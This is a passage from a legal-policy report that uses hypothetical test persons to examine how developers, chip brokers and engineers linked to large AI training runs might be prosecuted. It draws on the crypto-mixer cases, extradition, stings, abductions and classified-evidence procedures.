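The law behind that conviction, section 1960 of the federal criminal code, covers a business that lacks a required state licence, one that has not registered with the Treasury, and one that transmits money its operator knows to be criminal. Prosecutors first relied on the last two categories. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025) reports that they dropped the registration claim in May 2025, a month after the Justice Department told its staff to stop regulating the industry through prosecutions. When the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an "unlicensed" business, prosecutors were therefore no longer claiming that he had needed to register.

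Roman Storm's lawyers argue that the remaining category applies only to businesses that have registered. Prosecutors answer that, under that reading, a business could move unlimited criminal money as long as it also failed to register, according to L33tz, in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*. The prosecutors' reading fits the statute better, because the category covers any money transmitting business that "otherwise involves" criminal money. But before the trial, the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, spoke of "the craziness of what the charge looks like".

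Failla had also ruled in 2024 that a business can transmit money without controlling it. DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm to face trial, judge rules* reports that Storm had compared Tornado Cash to a self-driving car whose owner had thrown away the key, and that Failla considered this irrelevant. If higher courts agree with her, developers will not avoid liability under section 1960 just by making their software impossible to change.

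Storm asked Failla to acquit him on all counts. At the hearing in April 2026, she told prosecutors that she would be concerned if their theory was that he was guilty merely because he kept the business going while knowing about the misuse. L33tz (2026) reports in *Vegas 2026* that Storm's lawyer asked when Storm should have walked away, and answered "Nobody knows". The defence also pointed to a Supreme Court ruling from that spring that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' music piracy. Prosecutors called the ruling "inapposite" in a letter quoted by Inner City Press (2026). Cox's case was a civil copyright case and does not settle Storm's, but Cox also knew about the misuse and kept providing the service.

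Failla had not ruled by late August, when she scheduled a retrial on the two undecided counts for 26 April 2027. Those counts together carry up to 40 years in prison, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

### Pertsev and the Samourai founders

A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Like Storm, he argued that the pools ran by themselves. The judges replied that the pools worked as the founders had designed them, and that the founders had built a powerful tool for hiding money with almost no means of keeping criminals out. Under Dutch law, people act intentionally if they knowingly accept a considerable chance of the result, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Pertsev wanted hackers to use his software. That standard is closer to recklessness than to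 the intent that American law requires of an accomplice. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him with an electronic tag so he could prepare his appeal.

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, the founders of Samourai Wallet, ran a server that organised groups of bitcoin users to combine their payments. The server never held the keys to anyone's money. According to L33tz, officials at FinCEN, the Treasury agency that registers money transmitters, had told prosecutors that this strongly suggested Samourai did not need to register. But the founders had promoted the service to criminals. Hill had recommended it on a darknet forum to people who wanted to clean dirty bitcoin, and Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin".

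Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a money transmitting business that they knew handled criminal money. In return, prosecutors dropped a laundering charge that carried up to 20 years in prison. In November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years, the maximum, and Hill to four. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* treats much of the evidence of intent in the two American cases as bad jokes, such as the Samourai founders' public invitation to Russian oligarchs. Jurors might have agreed, but because of the pleas, no jury heard the case or decided whether organising payments amounts to transmitting money.

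Mixers that hold their customers' money raise fewer legal doubts. Roman Sterlingov ran one called Bitcoin Fog, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the dispute was over the trial's location and the forensic evidence linking him to the service.

### Can a government sanction a program?

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash itself, which made it illegal for Americans to use it. Six users challenged the decision. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not "property" that the Treasury could block, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*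 (2026).

This ruling is of limited help to Storm. The Rage reports that prosecutors told the court the validity of those sanctions was irrelevant to the criminal case, because the charged business included the founders' conduct and the relayers, third parties who process withdrawals for a fee. The Lazarus Group was also under separate US sanctions. A government can therefore punish people for dealing with a sanctioned customer even when it cannot sanction the software itself.

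### What protection developers have

In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that people who merely contribute code are not guilty unless they specifically intend to help a crime. He also said the department would not approve new charges under the criminal-money category of section 1960 if software is "truly decentralized", only automates payments between users, and gives no third party custody and control over their assets. WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) notes that he did not rule out other charges if there is criminal intent. Jake Chervinsky, a lawyer at a cryptocurrency investment firm, pointed out that a jury had just convicted Storm "on this exact charge under this exact circumstance", according to The Block's *'Writing code without ill intent is not a crime,'* (2025). The department nevertheless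 asked for a retrial.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, offered a shorter test in April 2026, saying that developers are safe if they are not "helping and knowing" that a third party is using their work to commit crimes. Both "helping" and "knowing" are imprecise. L33tz points out that the evidence of Storm's knowledge included emails from strangers about misuse and his Google searches about hacks. If receiving such an email were enough to show knowledge, anyone could make a developer a suspect by sending one.

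Developers have also struggled to get a court's opinion in advance. Michael Lewellen sued over Pharos, a privacy tool that he had not released for fear of prosecution under section 1960. *Crypto Developer Loses Bid To Block Potential DOJ Action* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that a Texas court dismissed the suit in March 2026 because he had not shown a substantial threat of prosecution. His lawyers argue in the appeal brief, published by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center (2026), that the threat is credible and that the First Amendment arguably protects publishing the software. Lewellen still faces a risk because the Justice Department's present policy does not bind future prosecutors.

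A statute would be more reliable. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. A draft included language from the earlier proposed Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, under which developers who don't control users' money would not count as money transmitters. Another bill to protect developers from prosecution followed in February 2026. These bills concern digital assets and would not protect someone who writes AI training software.

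### Code as speech

Two older cases on export controls would give developers of AI software a better precedent. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program, sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

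Neither case established a right to do whatever the code makes possible. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Failla relied on this distinction when she ruled that Storm's code was not protected to the extent he used it to make a computer perform functions. Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* argues that *Corley* is no longer good law, because the Supreme Court protected the sale of doctors' prescription data in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) without asking whether the data was expressive enough.

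This probably claims too much for *Sorrell*, because a list of prescriptions does nothing until a person reads it, whereas a mixer moves money. Coin Center also concedes that no court has explicitly overruled *Corley*. The older cases still make it hard to punish someone just for publishing training software, and American export rules generally exclude software that anyone can download, apart from some encryption software. Someone who runs the software for others has much less protection. The test developer might lack even that protection, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

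### Training one model in many places

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange their results after every step, so companies put them in the same building or connect them with very fast cables. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each exchange would involve about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much over a one-gigabit internet connection would take 19 minutes, while computing the step might take seconds.

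Decentralised training avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the accumulated changes, often heavily compressed. The software averages the changes from all the sites, and each site continues from the result. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that sites could train for 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality.

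In late 2024 Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B paper reported training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work. By the same rule, that run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times as much as the run 16 months earlier but less than half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The test engineer's run was 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's, well beyond what anyone has publicly shown to work over the internet.

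### Where the comparison with mixers fails

The case for prosecuting developers of training software by analogy with mixers depends on five premises.

| Premise | Mixers | Decentralised training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The users commit a crime | Hackers moved stolen money | Training a large model is not an offence |
| The developer's own activity is regulated | Section 1960, as prosecutors read it | No licence or registration for training software |
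| The developer runs something for the users | A website or a server | True of coordinators but not of people who only publish |
| The developer knows about the crime | Public blockchain, news reports, emails | No public record of who trained what |
| The developer profits | Fees or tokens | Often not, though some networks pay participants |

The analogy fails at the first premise, because nobody can be an accomplice to a lawful act. It also fails at the second, because mixers were prosecuted under existing financial laws, whereas no statute makes a developer responsible for checking who trains a model or how large it becomes. American rules do restrict what US citizens can do for certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence projects, even if they export nothing, but those rules depend on the project's purpose rather than the size of the training run.

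A ban on unauthorised training would create the crime that is now missing, and the other premises would then matter. Knowledge would be the hardest to prove, because a developer whose software runs on other people's machines may never see who is using it. In Storm's case, the FBI could publicly identify the blockchain address that held the money stolen by the Lazarus Group, and Storm could watch the money arrive.

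### Three versions of the test developer

Suppose Germany bans large unlicensed training runs and the test developer then does what she did before. She only publishes code, earns nothing and has no agreement with anyone. Her bug fix for the anonymous user is the main evidence against her, because she knew it would help link dozens of sites. But she published the fix for everyone, and many lawful projects would want it.

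In German courts, someone whose ordinary act helps a criminal is guilty if she knew that he was bent on committing a crime. If she merely thought it possible, she is usually innocent, unless the risk she saw was so high that she was in effect supporting someone obviously inclined to break the law. The developer suspected that the user was a large laboratory, but a large laboratory might well have a licence, so she should probably be acquitted. If the user had told her that the run was unlicensed and she had fixed the bug anyway, a conviction would be much more likely.

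If she **coordinates the run**, her position is far worse. A coordinator decides which machines can join, gives each one its share of the data and merges the results. She can also estimate the total computation and stop the run. Her role resembles running the Samourai server, but it is stronger evidence of guilt because, under a training ban, the run itself would be the offence, and she would be committing it rather than helping someone else. Working unpaid would be no defence. Even without a training ban, she could face charges if she knew the servers had been smuggled, because ECRA prohibits using such goods.

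The third version **contributes a single machine** with eight H100 chips. Over 90 days it would perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or one four-thousandth of the engineer's run. That is too little to break a limit on its own, so her guilt would depend on what she knew about the whole run. *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* (Protos, 2026) reports that a prosecutor at Storm's hearing in April 2026 seemed to suggest that people whose money was mixed with criminals' money might be liable too. In practice prosecutors have been more selective. They did not charge Chainalysis, a company that helped them trace transactions in the Storm case, although it had earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. A training law that made every contributor liable would leave thousands of people relying on prosecutors to show the same restraint. It would be fairer to prosecute only contributors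 who knew that the run was unlicensed, and to let the others disconnect when the regulator published a warning.

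## Arresting suspects abroad

Of the four test persons, only the company is in the United States. The broker, the developer and the engineer will face an American judge only if another government hands them over or they travel somewhere the police will arrest them.

### Extradition and the alternatives

| Method | What happens | Consent of another state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extradition | One state formally surrenders a suspect to another for trial | Needed from the state where the suspect is |
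| Deportation | A state expels a foreigner under its immigration law, and police arrest him where he lands | The expelling state decides for itself |
| Luring | Agents trick a suspect into travelling | Not needed for the trick, but a third country must agree to arrest and surrender him |
| Undercover sting | Agents pose as buyers, sellers or accomplices | Needed only if they work on another state's territory |
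| Abduction | Agents, or people they pay, seize the suspect by force | Required by international law, but the abductors act without it |

Investigators often combine these methods, for example by running a sting online, luring the suspect to a friendly country and requesting extradition from there. In its manual, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to consult its international office before luring anyone. Some countries will not extradite someone who was tricked into entering, and others regard luring someone off their territory as a violation of their sovereignty.

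Governments sometimes prefer deportation because extradition comes with conditions. Aine Davis, a British man imprisoned in Turkey for belonging to a terrorist group, was also a suspect in Britain. *Aine Davis v The King* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, describes the advice the home secretary received in 2021. Extradition would guarantee his return, but Britain could try him only for the offences in its request, and Turkey would probably refuse because Britain had refused Turkish requests. If Turkey deported him instead, Britain could add charges later. The home secretary decided to wait, and Turkey deported him in August 2022.

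### How an extradition request works

The prosecutor first obtains a charge and an arrest warrant. If the suspect is about to travel, the prosecutor can ask the destination country for a provisional arrest and send the full extradition request later, usually within about two months. The request goes from government to government, with a description of the offence and the evidence. A judge in the requested country then checks whether the request meets the treaty's conditions. If it does, a minister usually makes the final decision. The suspect can challenge both the judge's ruling and the minister's.

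The 1978 extradition treaty between the United States and Mexico, which the US Supreme Court examined in *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), has most of the usual conditions. The requesting country must supply sufficient evidence. It cannot obtain someone whom the other country has already tried for the same offence, or whose offence is too old to prosecute. Its courts may then try the person only for the offences covered by the extradition, a rule known as specialty.

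The treaty also excludes political offences, of which treason is the standard example. A chip smuggler could argue that export controls are a tool of foreign policy, so breaking them is a political offence. This argument is weak for a broker who acted for money. It would be stronger for an engineer in a state laboratory if the country requesting his extradition let its own laboratories do the same work.

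Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Chinese law forbids it, and TheBlaze's *US officials reveal charges against Chinese spy who was captured in Belgium* (2018) notes that China and the United States also have no extradition treaty. The German constitution allows the extradition of Germans only to EU countries and international courts, so the developer cannot be extradited to the United States while she stays in Berlin. The US treaty with Mexico requires a country that refuses to surrender a citizen to pass the case to its own prosecutors if they have jurisdiction. Such a rule would not help in the developer's case, because she has not broken any German law.

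### When only one country has the crime

Extradition normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be an offence in both countries (Lim, 2020, *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou's Application to End Extradition Hearings*). The two offences need not have the same name, which mattered in the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer.

Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018 at the United States' request. American prosecutors alleged that she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's links to a company doing business in Iran, which could have led the bank to break American sanctions. Meng's lawyers argued that this was really a sanctions case, and Canada had no equivalent sanctions at the time. In May 2020 Heather Holmes, a judge in British Columbia, rejected the argument. She held that lying to the bank would be fraud in Canada,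 an offence with "a vast potential scope", according to Peters & Peters' *Canadian court rules charges against Meng Wanzhou pass ‘double criminality’ test* (2020). She treated the sanctions only as background explaining why the bank could lose money.

A commentary posted alongside the judgment on NetEase, a Chinese web portal, complained that Canada could now seize anyone the United States accused, with or without evidence. This exaggerates the ruling, because Holmes assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether they described a crime, and left the evidence for a later hearing. Meng also argued that Canadian border officers had misused their powers when they questioned her, and The Advocate reports that she won an order for documents on this point. Holmes never ruled on the extradition. In September 2021 Meng signed a deferred prosecution agreement, admitted that she had made untrue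 statements to the bank, and flew home. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2022.

An extradition request over illegal exports can fail if the case does not involve a lie that counts as fraud. In 2010 a Paris court refused to extradite Majid Kakavand, an Iranian engineer accused of sending American electronics to Iran through Malaysia, because French law did not require a licence for those goods. European countries do extradite people over exports that they also control. Spain, for example, extradited a man named Bükey in July 2022. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to break American arms export and sanctions laws and was sentenced to 28 months in prison, according to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an American agency that investigates smuggling.

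The test broker would probably fail to block extradition on this ground. Malaysia has an extradition treaty with the United States, and since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips. The broker also obtained the servers by lying about where they would stay, which resembles the offence of cheating under Malaysian law.

The engineer has a better defence. Suppose French police arrest him at his annual conference on an ECRA charge of using servers he knew had been illegally exported. Another country's export law may punish only the exporter. He also did not lie to anyone about the servers, so prosecutors could not present the case as fraud. If Congress banned large training runs and France did not, a charge of illegal training would fail too. If both countries had bans but one set its limit at 10^24 FLOP and the other at 10^25, a run of 5 × 10^24 would be a crime in only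 one of them, though the engineer's run of 10^26 would exceed both limits.

### Two men who travelled and one who did not

In 2004 Amir Ardebili, an engineer who bought military equipment for the Iranian government, contacted an electronics seller in Philadelphia. WHYY's *Iranian arms dealer pleads guilty in Delaware court* reports that the seller was an undercover storefront. Ardebili, who lived in Iran, was trying to buy parts for fighter planes and missile guidance systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian arms trafficker sentenced to 5 years*. American agents negotiated with him for three years and then invited him to Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, to complete a deal. The authorities arrested him there on 2 October 2007.

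Agents seized Ardebili's laptop, which held extensive records of his purchases. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Inventive U.S. Sting Operation Catches Iran-Based Military Equipment Smuggler* explains that ICE kept the case secret to follow these leads. Georgia surrendered him in January 2008, and he secretly pleaded guilty that May. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2010) reports that the secrecy no longer served a purpose once a contact in Asia vanished. Prosecutors announced the case in December 2009, and a judge sentenced him to five years that month. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iranian Government Procurement Agent Sent Military Electronics to Iran*, the United States reportedly deported him to Iran after he served his sentence.

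Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in a regional office of China's Ministry of State Security. Using a false name, he cultivated an engineer at the American aircraft engine maker GE Aviation and asked him for technical information. GE was by then working with the FBI. In February 2018 the two men began discussing a meeting in Europe during one of the engineer's business trips, and Xu asked him for a list of the files on his work computer, according to the US Department of Justice. On 1 April Xu travelled to Belgium, where police arrested him under an American criminal complaint.

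Belgium extradited Xu six months later, even though he was a state official, which can raise a question of immunity. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his conviction and sentence in *United States v. Xu* (2024). That November, the United States sent him home in an exchange in which China freed three Americans.

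A lure fails if the suspect stays in their home country. Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, allegedly supplied Iran's ballistic missile programme through a large network of front companies. The New York County district attorney announced a 118-count indictment against him and one of his companies in 2009. Federal prosecutors added charges of sanctions violations, fraud and money laundering in 2014, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014) called the reward unprecedented in American efforts against suppliers of banned weapons programmes. The United States has never announced his arrest.

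An indictment can lead to a suspect's arrest abroad, whereas sanctions don't. Li, who was charged in 2014, could be detained and extradited if he visits a country willing to hand him over, as could the fugitive in the Super Micro-linked case. Export Law Blog doubted that the charges against Li would achieve much, because the Treasury had already blacklisted his companies and the authorities had seized millions of dollars without convicting him. That is mostly fair as far as his money is concerned.

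### Stings and entrapment

Undercover agents may offer a suspect the chance to commit a crime, but American law bars a conviction if they persuaded someone who was not already inclined to commit it. Once the defence shows that agents induced the crime, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was already inclined to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this inclination must have existed before agents first approached the defendant.

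Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought magazines with photographs of naked boys before Congress banned such purchases. Agents then wrote to him under invented names for 26 months until he ordered something illegal. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, partly because buying something while it is legal does not prove a willingness to buy it after a ban. The same reasoning would protect an engineer who had trained large models before a ban on doing so. Prosecutors would also need more than evidence that a developer had argued in public that nobody should need permission, because holding that opinion does not amount to planning to break the law.

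Ardebili would have struggled to claim entrapment because he had contacted the storefront first. In a chip case, prosecutors would look for evidence that the broker had made earlier deals, accepted quickly and suggested ways to hide the destination. If the broker had refused several times and the agent had kept offering more money, a jury might well acquit him.

English law focuses on how the agents behaved. The House of Lords confirmed in *Regina v Latif; Regina v Shahzad* that entrapment is not a defence, although a judge can exclude the evidence or halt the case. Agents may offer an ordinary opportunity to break the law, but they may not pressure the person or cause a crime that would not otherwise have happened.

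### Kidnapped defendants

In the United States, an illegal capture does not normally prevent a trial. The rule comes from *Ker v. Illinois* (1886). A messenger had gone to Peru with the papers to request Frederick Ker's extradition, but kidnapped him instead. The Supreme Court upheld Ker's conviction for larceny. In *Frisbie v. Collins* (1952), the Court applied the same rule to a man whom Michigan officers had seized in Chicago, reasoning that due process requires only a fair trial.

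The rule faced a harder test after Enrique Camarena, an American drug enforcement agent, was murdered in Mexico. American officials believed that a Mexican doctor, Humberto Alvarez-Machain, had kept Camarena alive so that others could continue to torture him. They offered a reward for the doctor's delivery, and in April 1990 kidnappers took him from his office in Guadalajara and flew him to Texas. Mexico protested. Two lower courts held that the abduction violated the extradition treaty and that the United States had to return him to Mexico.

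The US Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that the abduction might have been "shocking" and illegal under international law, but held that the treaty did not forbid it. The decision whether to return Alvarez-Machain therefore belonged to the president. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the treaty's detailed conditions would serve little purpose if either country could kidnap the person it wanted. At trial, the judge acquitted Alvarez-Machain for lack of evidence.

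A year later the House of Lords took the opposite view in the case of Bennett, a New Zealander suspected of buying a helicopter in England by fraud. The police had traced him to South Africa but decided not to seek his extradition. According to the House of Lords' *R v Horseferry Road Magistrates Court ex parte Bennett (A.P.)* (1993), Bennett said that English and South African police had instead arranged to put him on a flight to Heathrow, handcuffed to his seat. The English police denied this. The Lords assumed his account was true to settle the law, and held that a court can halt a prosecution if the authorities brought the defendant to the country in disregard of extradition procedures. When the case returned to the lower court, the judges found that the police had colluded improperly, according to The Independent's *Police collusion on jet stopover was improper*.

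Lord Lowry pointed out that a kidnapped suspect, unlike an extradited one, could face any charge. Lord Oliver dissented. He argued that a criminal court's duty is to try the case fairly, and that the defendant can sue the officers or have them prosecuted (quoted by Chima in *Regina v. Horseferry Road Magistrates Court (Respondents) ex parte Bennett (A.P.)*). Those remedies are of little use to a prisoner whose kidnappers acted in another country.

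The English rule does not forbid every trick. In *Latif*, an informer and customs officers lured a Pakistani heroin dealer to England to collect a delivery, and the Lords upheld his conviction. The High Court treated a false official promise differently in *Hauschildt, R (on the application of) v Highbury Corner Magistrates' Court* (2007). A detective had persuaded a fraud suspect to come from France by promising not to oppose bail, and then opposed it. The judge called this a clear abuse but thought granting bail was enough to remedy it.

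*Bennett* has changed how British officials behave. In the Davis case, the home secretary's advisers warned that Britain must not ask Turkey to deport him, because a court might later treat the request as a way around extradition. The judges found no evidence of misconduct and refused to halt the case.

The American rule makes it less likely that a guilty person escapes trial. But Zaid warned in a law review article on the Alvarez-Machain abduction that the rule invites other countries to abduct Americans. A government that banned large training runs could use the American argument to justify kidnapping an engineer from California. The English rule seems better for AI cases, since the arrests of Ardebili and Xu show that a lure can succeed without force and with the help of the country that makes the arrest.

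### Hostages and prisoner exchanges

Nine days after Canada arrested Meng, China detained two Canadians: Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat who worked for a research group, and Michael Spavor, who organised trips to North Korea. China accused them of endangering its national security and denied that their detention was connected to Meng's arrest. The denial is hard to believe, because China held them for more than 1,000 days and released them on the day she went home.

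Canada faced these consequences for enforcing an American warrant. Global Affairs Canada insisted in its *Statement on the Supreme Court of British Columbia decision on double criminality* (2020) that the judges were independent, but the justice minister had the power to end the extradition case. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau refused to use that power, arguing that giving in would put other Canadians at risk. Any European country that arrested the test engineer might face the same choice.

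The United States made a bargain with Iran in January 2016, on the day their nuclear agreement took effect. Iran released four Americans, including the journalist Jason Rezaian. President Obama granted clemency to seven people, most of them dual citizens, who had been charged or convicted over trade with Iran. The United States also dropped its cases against 14 Iranians abroad, saying it was unlikely to obtain their extradition.

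Supporters of such exchanges can say that they bring home people who should never have been in prison, and that dropping charges against unreachable fugitives gives up little. Critics answer that every exchange gives a government a reason to detain more foreigners. The critics also have a good point about the fugitives, since dropping the charges allowed them to travel again. Suspects can be arrested when they travel, as British police had shown in 2014 by arresting one of the 14 men's alleged suppliers at Heathrow.

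That supplier was Sihai Cheng, a Chinese broker who had sold Iran more than a thousand pressure sensors that could be used to enrich uranium. Britain extradited him to the United States. The exchange ended the charges against his alleged customer, Seyed Jamili, but 11 days later a judge in Boston sentenced Cheng to nine years. The engineer could likewise be freed in a trade while the test broker serves a sentence. The engineer's government would have a strong reason to detain somebody and trade for him, whereas Malaysia has little reason to do that for the broker, who runs a five-person trading firm.

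## Using secret intelligence in open court

A defendant in a criminal trial can see and challenge the evidence against him. Intelligence agencies often learn about a procurement network from a tapped phone, an informant in the buyer's office or a friendly government, and they don't want defence lawyers asking about these sources. An agency that reveals a source may lose it, and an informant may die, but the prosecution may collapse if the agency refuses to reveal it.

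### Leads, evidence and defence material

An agency risks least when it uses secret intelligence only as a lead. For example, it can tell customs officers which container to open, and they find the servers themselves. Prosecutors can then show the jury evidence from the search and the shipping papers, usually without mentioning the tip.

Prosecutors who play an intercepted call to the jury must let the defendant hear it too. At the trial of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, an American accused of plotting with al-Qaeda, jurors received complete copies of classified documents while he saw only edited ones. An appeals court held in 2008 that this violated his right to confront the evidence, but it upheld his conviction because the other evidence was so strong.

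Prosecutors have the least control over intelligence that the defence wants to use. In Germany, a trader named Vanaki was accused of arranging sales of dual-use equipment to Iranian front companies. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, his lawyers cited American intelligence findings that Iran had no nuclear weapons programme at the time. The United States had published those findings, so the defence could quote them. A prosecutor rebutting them might have to reveal what other agencies believed and how they knew it.

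### The American procedure

A defendant who knows secrets can threaten to expose them to stop the trial, a tactic called graymail. Concern about graymail led Congress to pass the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants*. Before then, prosecutors often could not tell until the trial which secrets would come out, so dropping the case was the safe choice.

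Suppose the test broker is on trial in New York. He claims that an American intelligence officer knew about his Chinese buyer and urged him to go ahead, and he wants to use her reports. Under the U.S. Code's *Classified Information Procedures Act* (2014), the case would proceed as follows:

1. If the government asks for a protective order, the judge must issue one. It prevents the defence from disclosing classified papers that the government hands over.
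2. Prosecutors can ask to delete secrets from those papers, or to replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. The judge may decide this after reading a written statement that the defence never sees.
3. The broker must give written notice of any secrets he expects to reveal. If he doesn't, the judge can bar him from using them.
4. The judge holds a hearing on whether each secret is relevant and admissible. The hearing must be private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one might disclose classified information.
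5. If the judge rules that the broker may use the reports, prosecutors can offer a substitute. They might admit that an American official knew on a certain date where the servers were going. The judge must accept this if it gives him "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
6. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the charges, unless a milder remedy would serve justice better. The judge could dismiss only some counts, exclude a witness's testimony, or decide the disputed point in the broker's favour.

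The government can appeal before any such order takes effect. If it loses, it can still release the secret instead of accepting whatever sanction the court imposes, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

In 1989, a US judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, because the Attorney General refused to release classified information about CIA stations and programmes. Fernandez was charged with lying about secret support for Nicaraguan rebels, and the judge had ruled that he needed the information for his defence.

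The U.S. Department of Justice's *2054. Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* states that the Act changes neither side's substantive rights. The Act cannot make up for evidence that prosecutors are unwilling to show the defendant. Its main benefit is that the government learns before the trial which secrets it would have to reveal to win a conviction. Its weak point is the second stage, where a judge who barely knows the defence case decides what would help it. Judges can reduce this problem by first letting defence lawyers explain their case in private.

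### A successful sanctions prosecution

In 2008 a Texas jury convicted the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity, and five of its leaders. The charges included breaking American sanctions by sending money to Palestinian committees that prosecutors said Hamas controlled. Much of the evidence came from years of secret wiretaps, and the government declassified the calls it played to the jury. Defence lawyers with security clearances could examine other intercepts, but could not discuss them with their clients while they remained classified.

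Two Israeli officials testified under false names, one of them as an expert on who controlled the committees. The defence objected that it could not investigate a witness's background without knowing his name. In *United States v. El-Mezain* (2011), an appeal court upheld the convictions, reasoning that the officials faced real danger and that the defence had plenty of other material for cross-examination. This answer is reasonable for a witness who only identifies seized documents, but less convincing for an expert, because jurors rely on his judgement and the defence needs to know whether he has been wrong before.

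### Matrix Churchill

In England, prosecutors must disclose material that might weaken their case or help the defence, but under the doctrine of public-interest immunity they can ask the judge for permission to withhold it if disclosure would seriously harm the public interest. In the most sensitive cases, the defence doesn't learn of the request. In *R v H* (2004), the House of Lords held that a judge must keep any withholding to the minimum and cannot allow it if it would make the trial unfair. If it would, prosecutors must disclose the material or abandon the case.

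An American Attorney General can block disclosure and accept the consequences, whereas a British minister who signs a certificate is only asking the judge to block it. This difference mattered in the 1992 trial of three executives from Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned machine-tool maker in Coventry. Customs prosecutors accused them of misleading the trade ministry by describing lathes for Iraq as civilian equipment when they knew Iraq would use them to make munitions.

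The executives replied that the government had known this all along. One of them, Paul Henderson, had given information about Iraqi arms factories to MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Several ministers signed certificates asking the judge to withhold official papers. The judge read the papers and ordered the prosecution to disclose many of them, and they supported the defence. Alan Clark, a former trade minister, then testified about what the government had known. His testimony further weakened the prosecution, and prosecutors dropped the case.

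If the judge had accepted the certificates in full, the jury might have convicted three men of deceiving officials, even though the officials had not been deceived. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised ministers in 1996 for claiming immunity for whole classes of documents regardless of their contents. Later that year, the government announced that it would claim immunity only where disclosure would cause real harm.

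The test broker could not rely on Matrix Churchill as directly. The British charges depended on the ministry having been deceived, but exporting without a licence is an offence under ECRA even if an American agency knows about it. Encouragement from an American official would still help him, because it would suggest that he didn't think he was breaking American law.

### The Tinner files

The Swiss government destroyed evidence in the Tinner case while prosecutors were still investigating. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. The official reason, given by cabinet member Pascal Couchepin in 2008, was that the papers included detailed plans for an atomic bomb, which Switzerland was not allowed to keep (Swissinfo, *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*).

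This would justify destroying the bomb plans, but it doesn't explain why the government also destroyed most of the accounts and anything that linked the family to the CIA. Albright and Rietz conclude that the cabinet hoped the case would collapse. The case survived because investigators had already shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA, and the order did not apply to those copies.

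At the end of 2008 prosecutors also found copies in their own archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. This time the authorities replaced the sensitive passages with filler text and kept the copies until the judgments were final. They then destroyed nearly all of them under IAEA supervision, as TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports. The cabinet could have done the same in 2007, which would have kept the bomb designs secret and left prosecutors with the accounts, without which the court could not trace the family's money.

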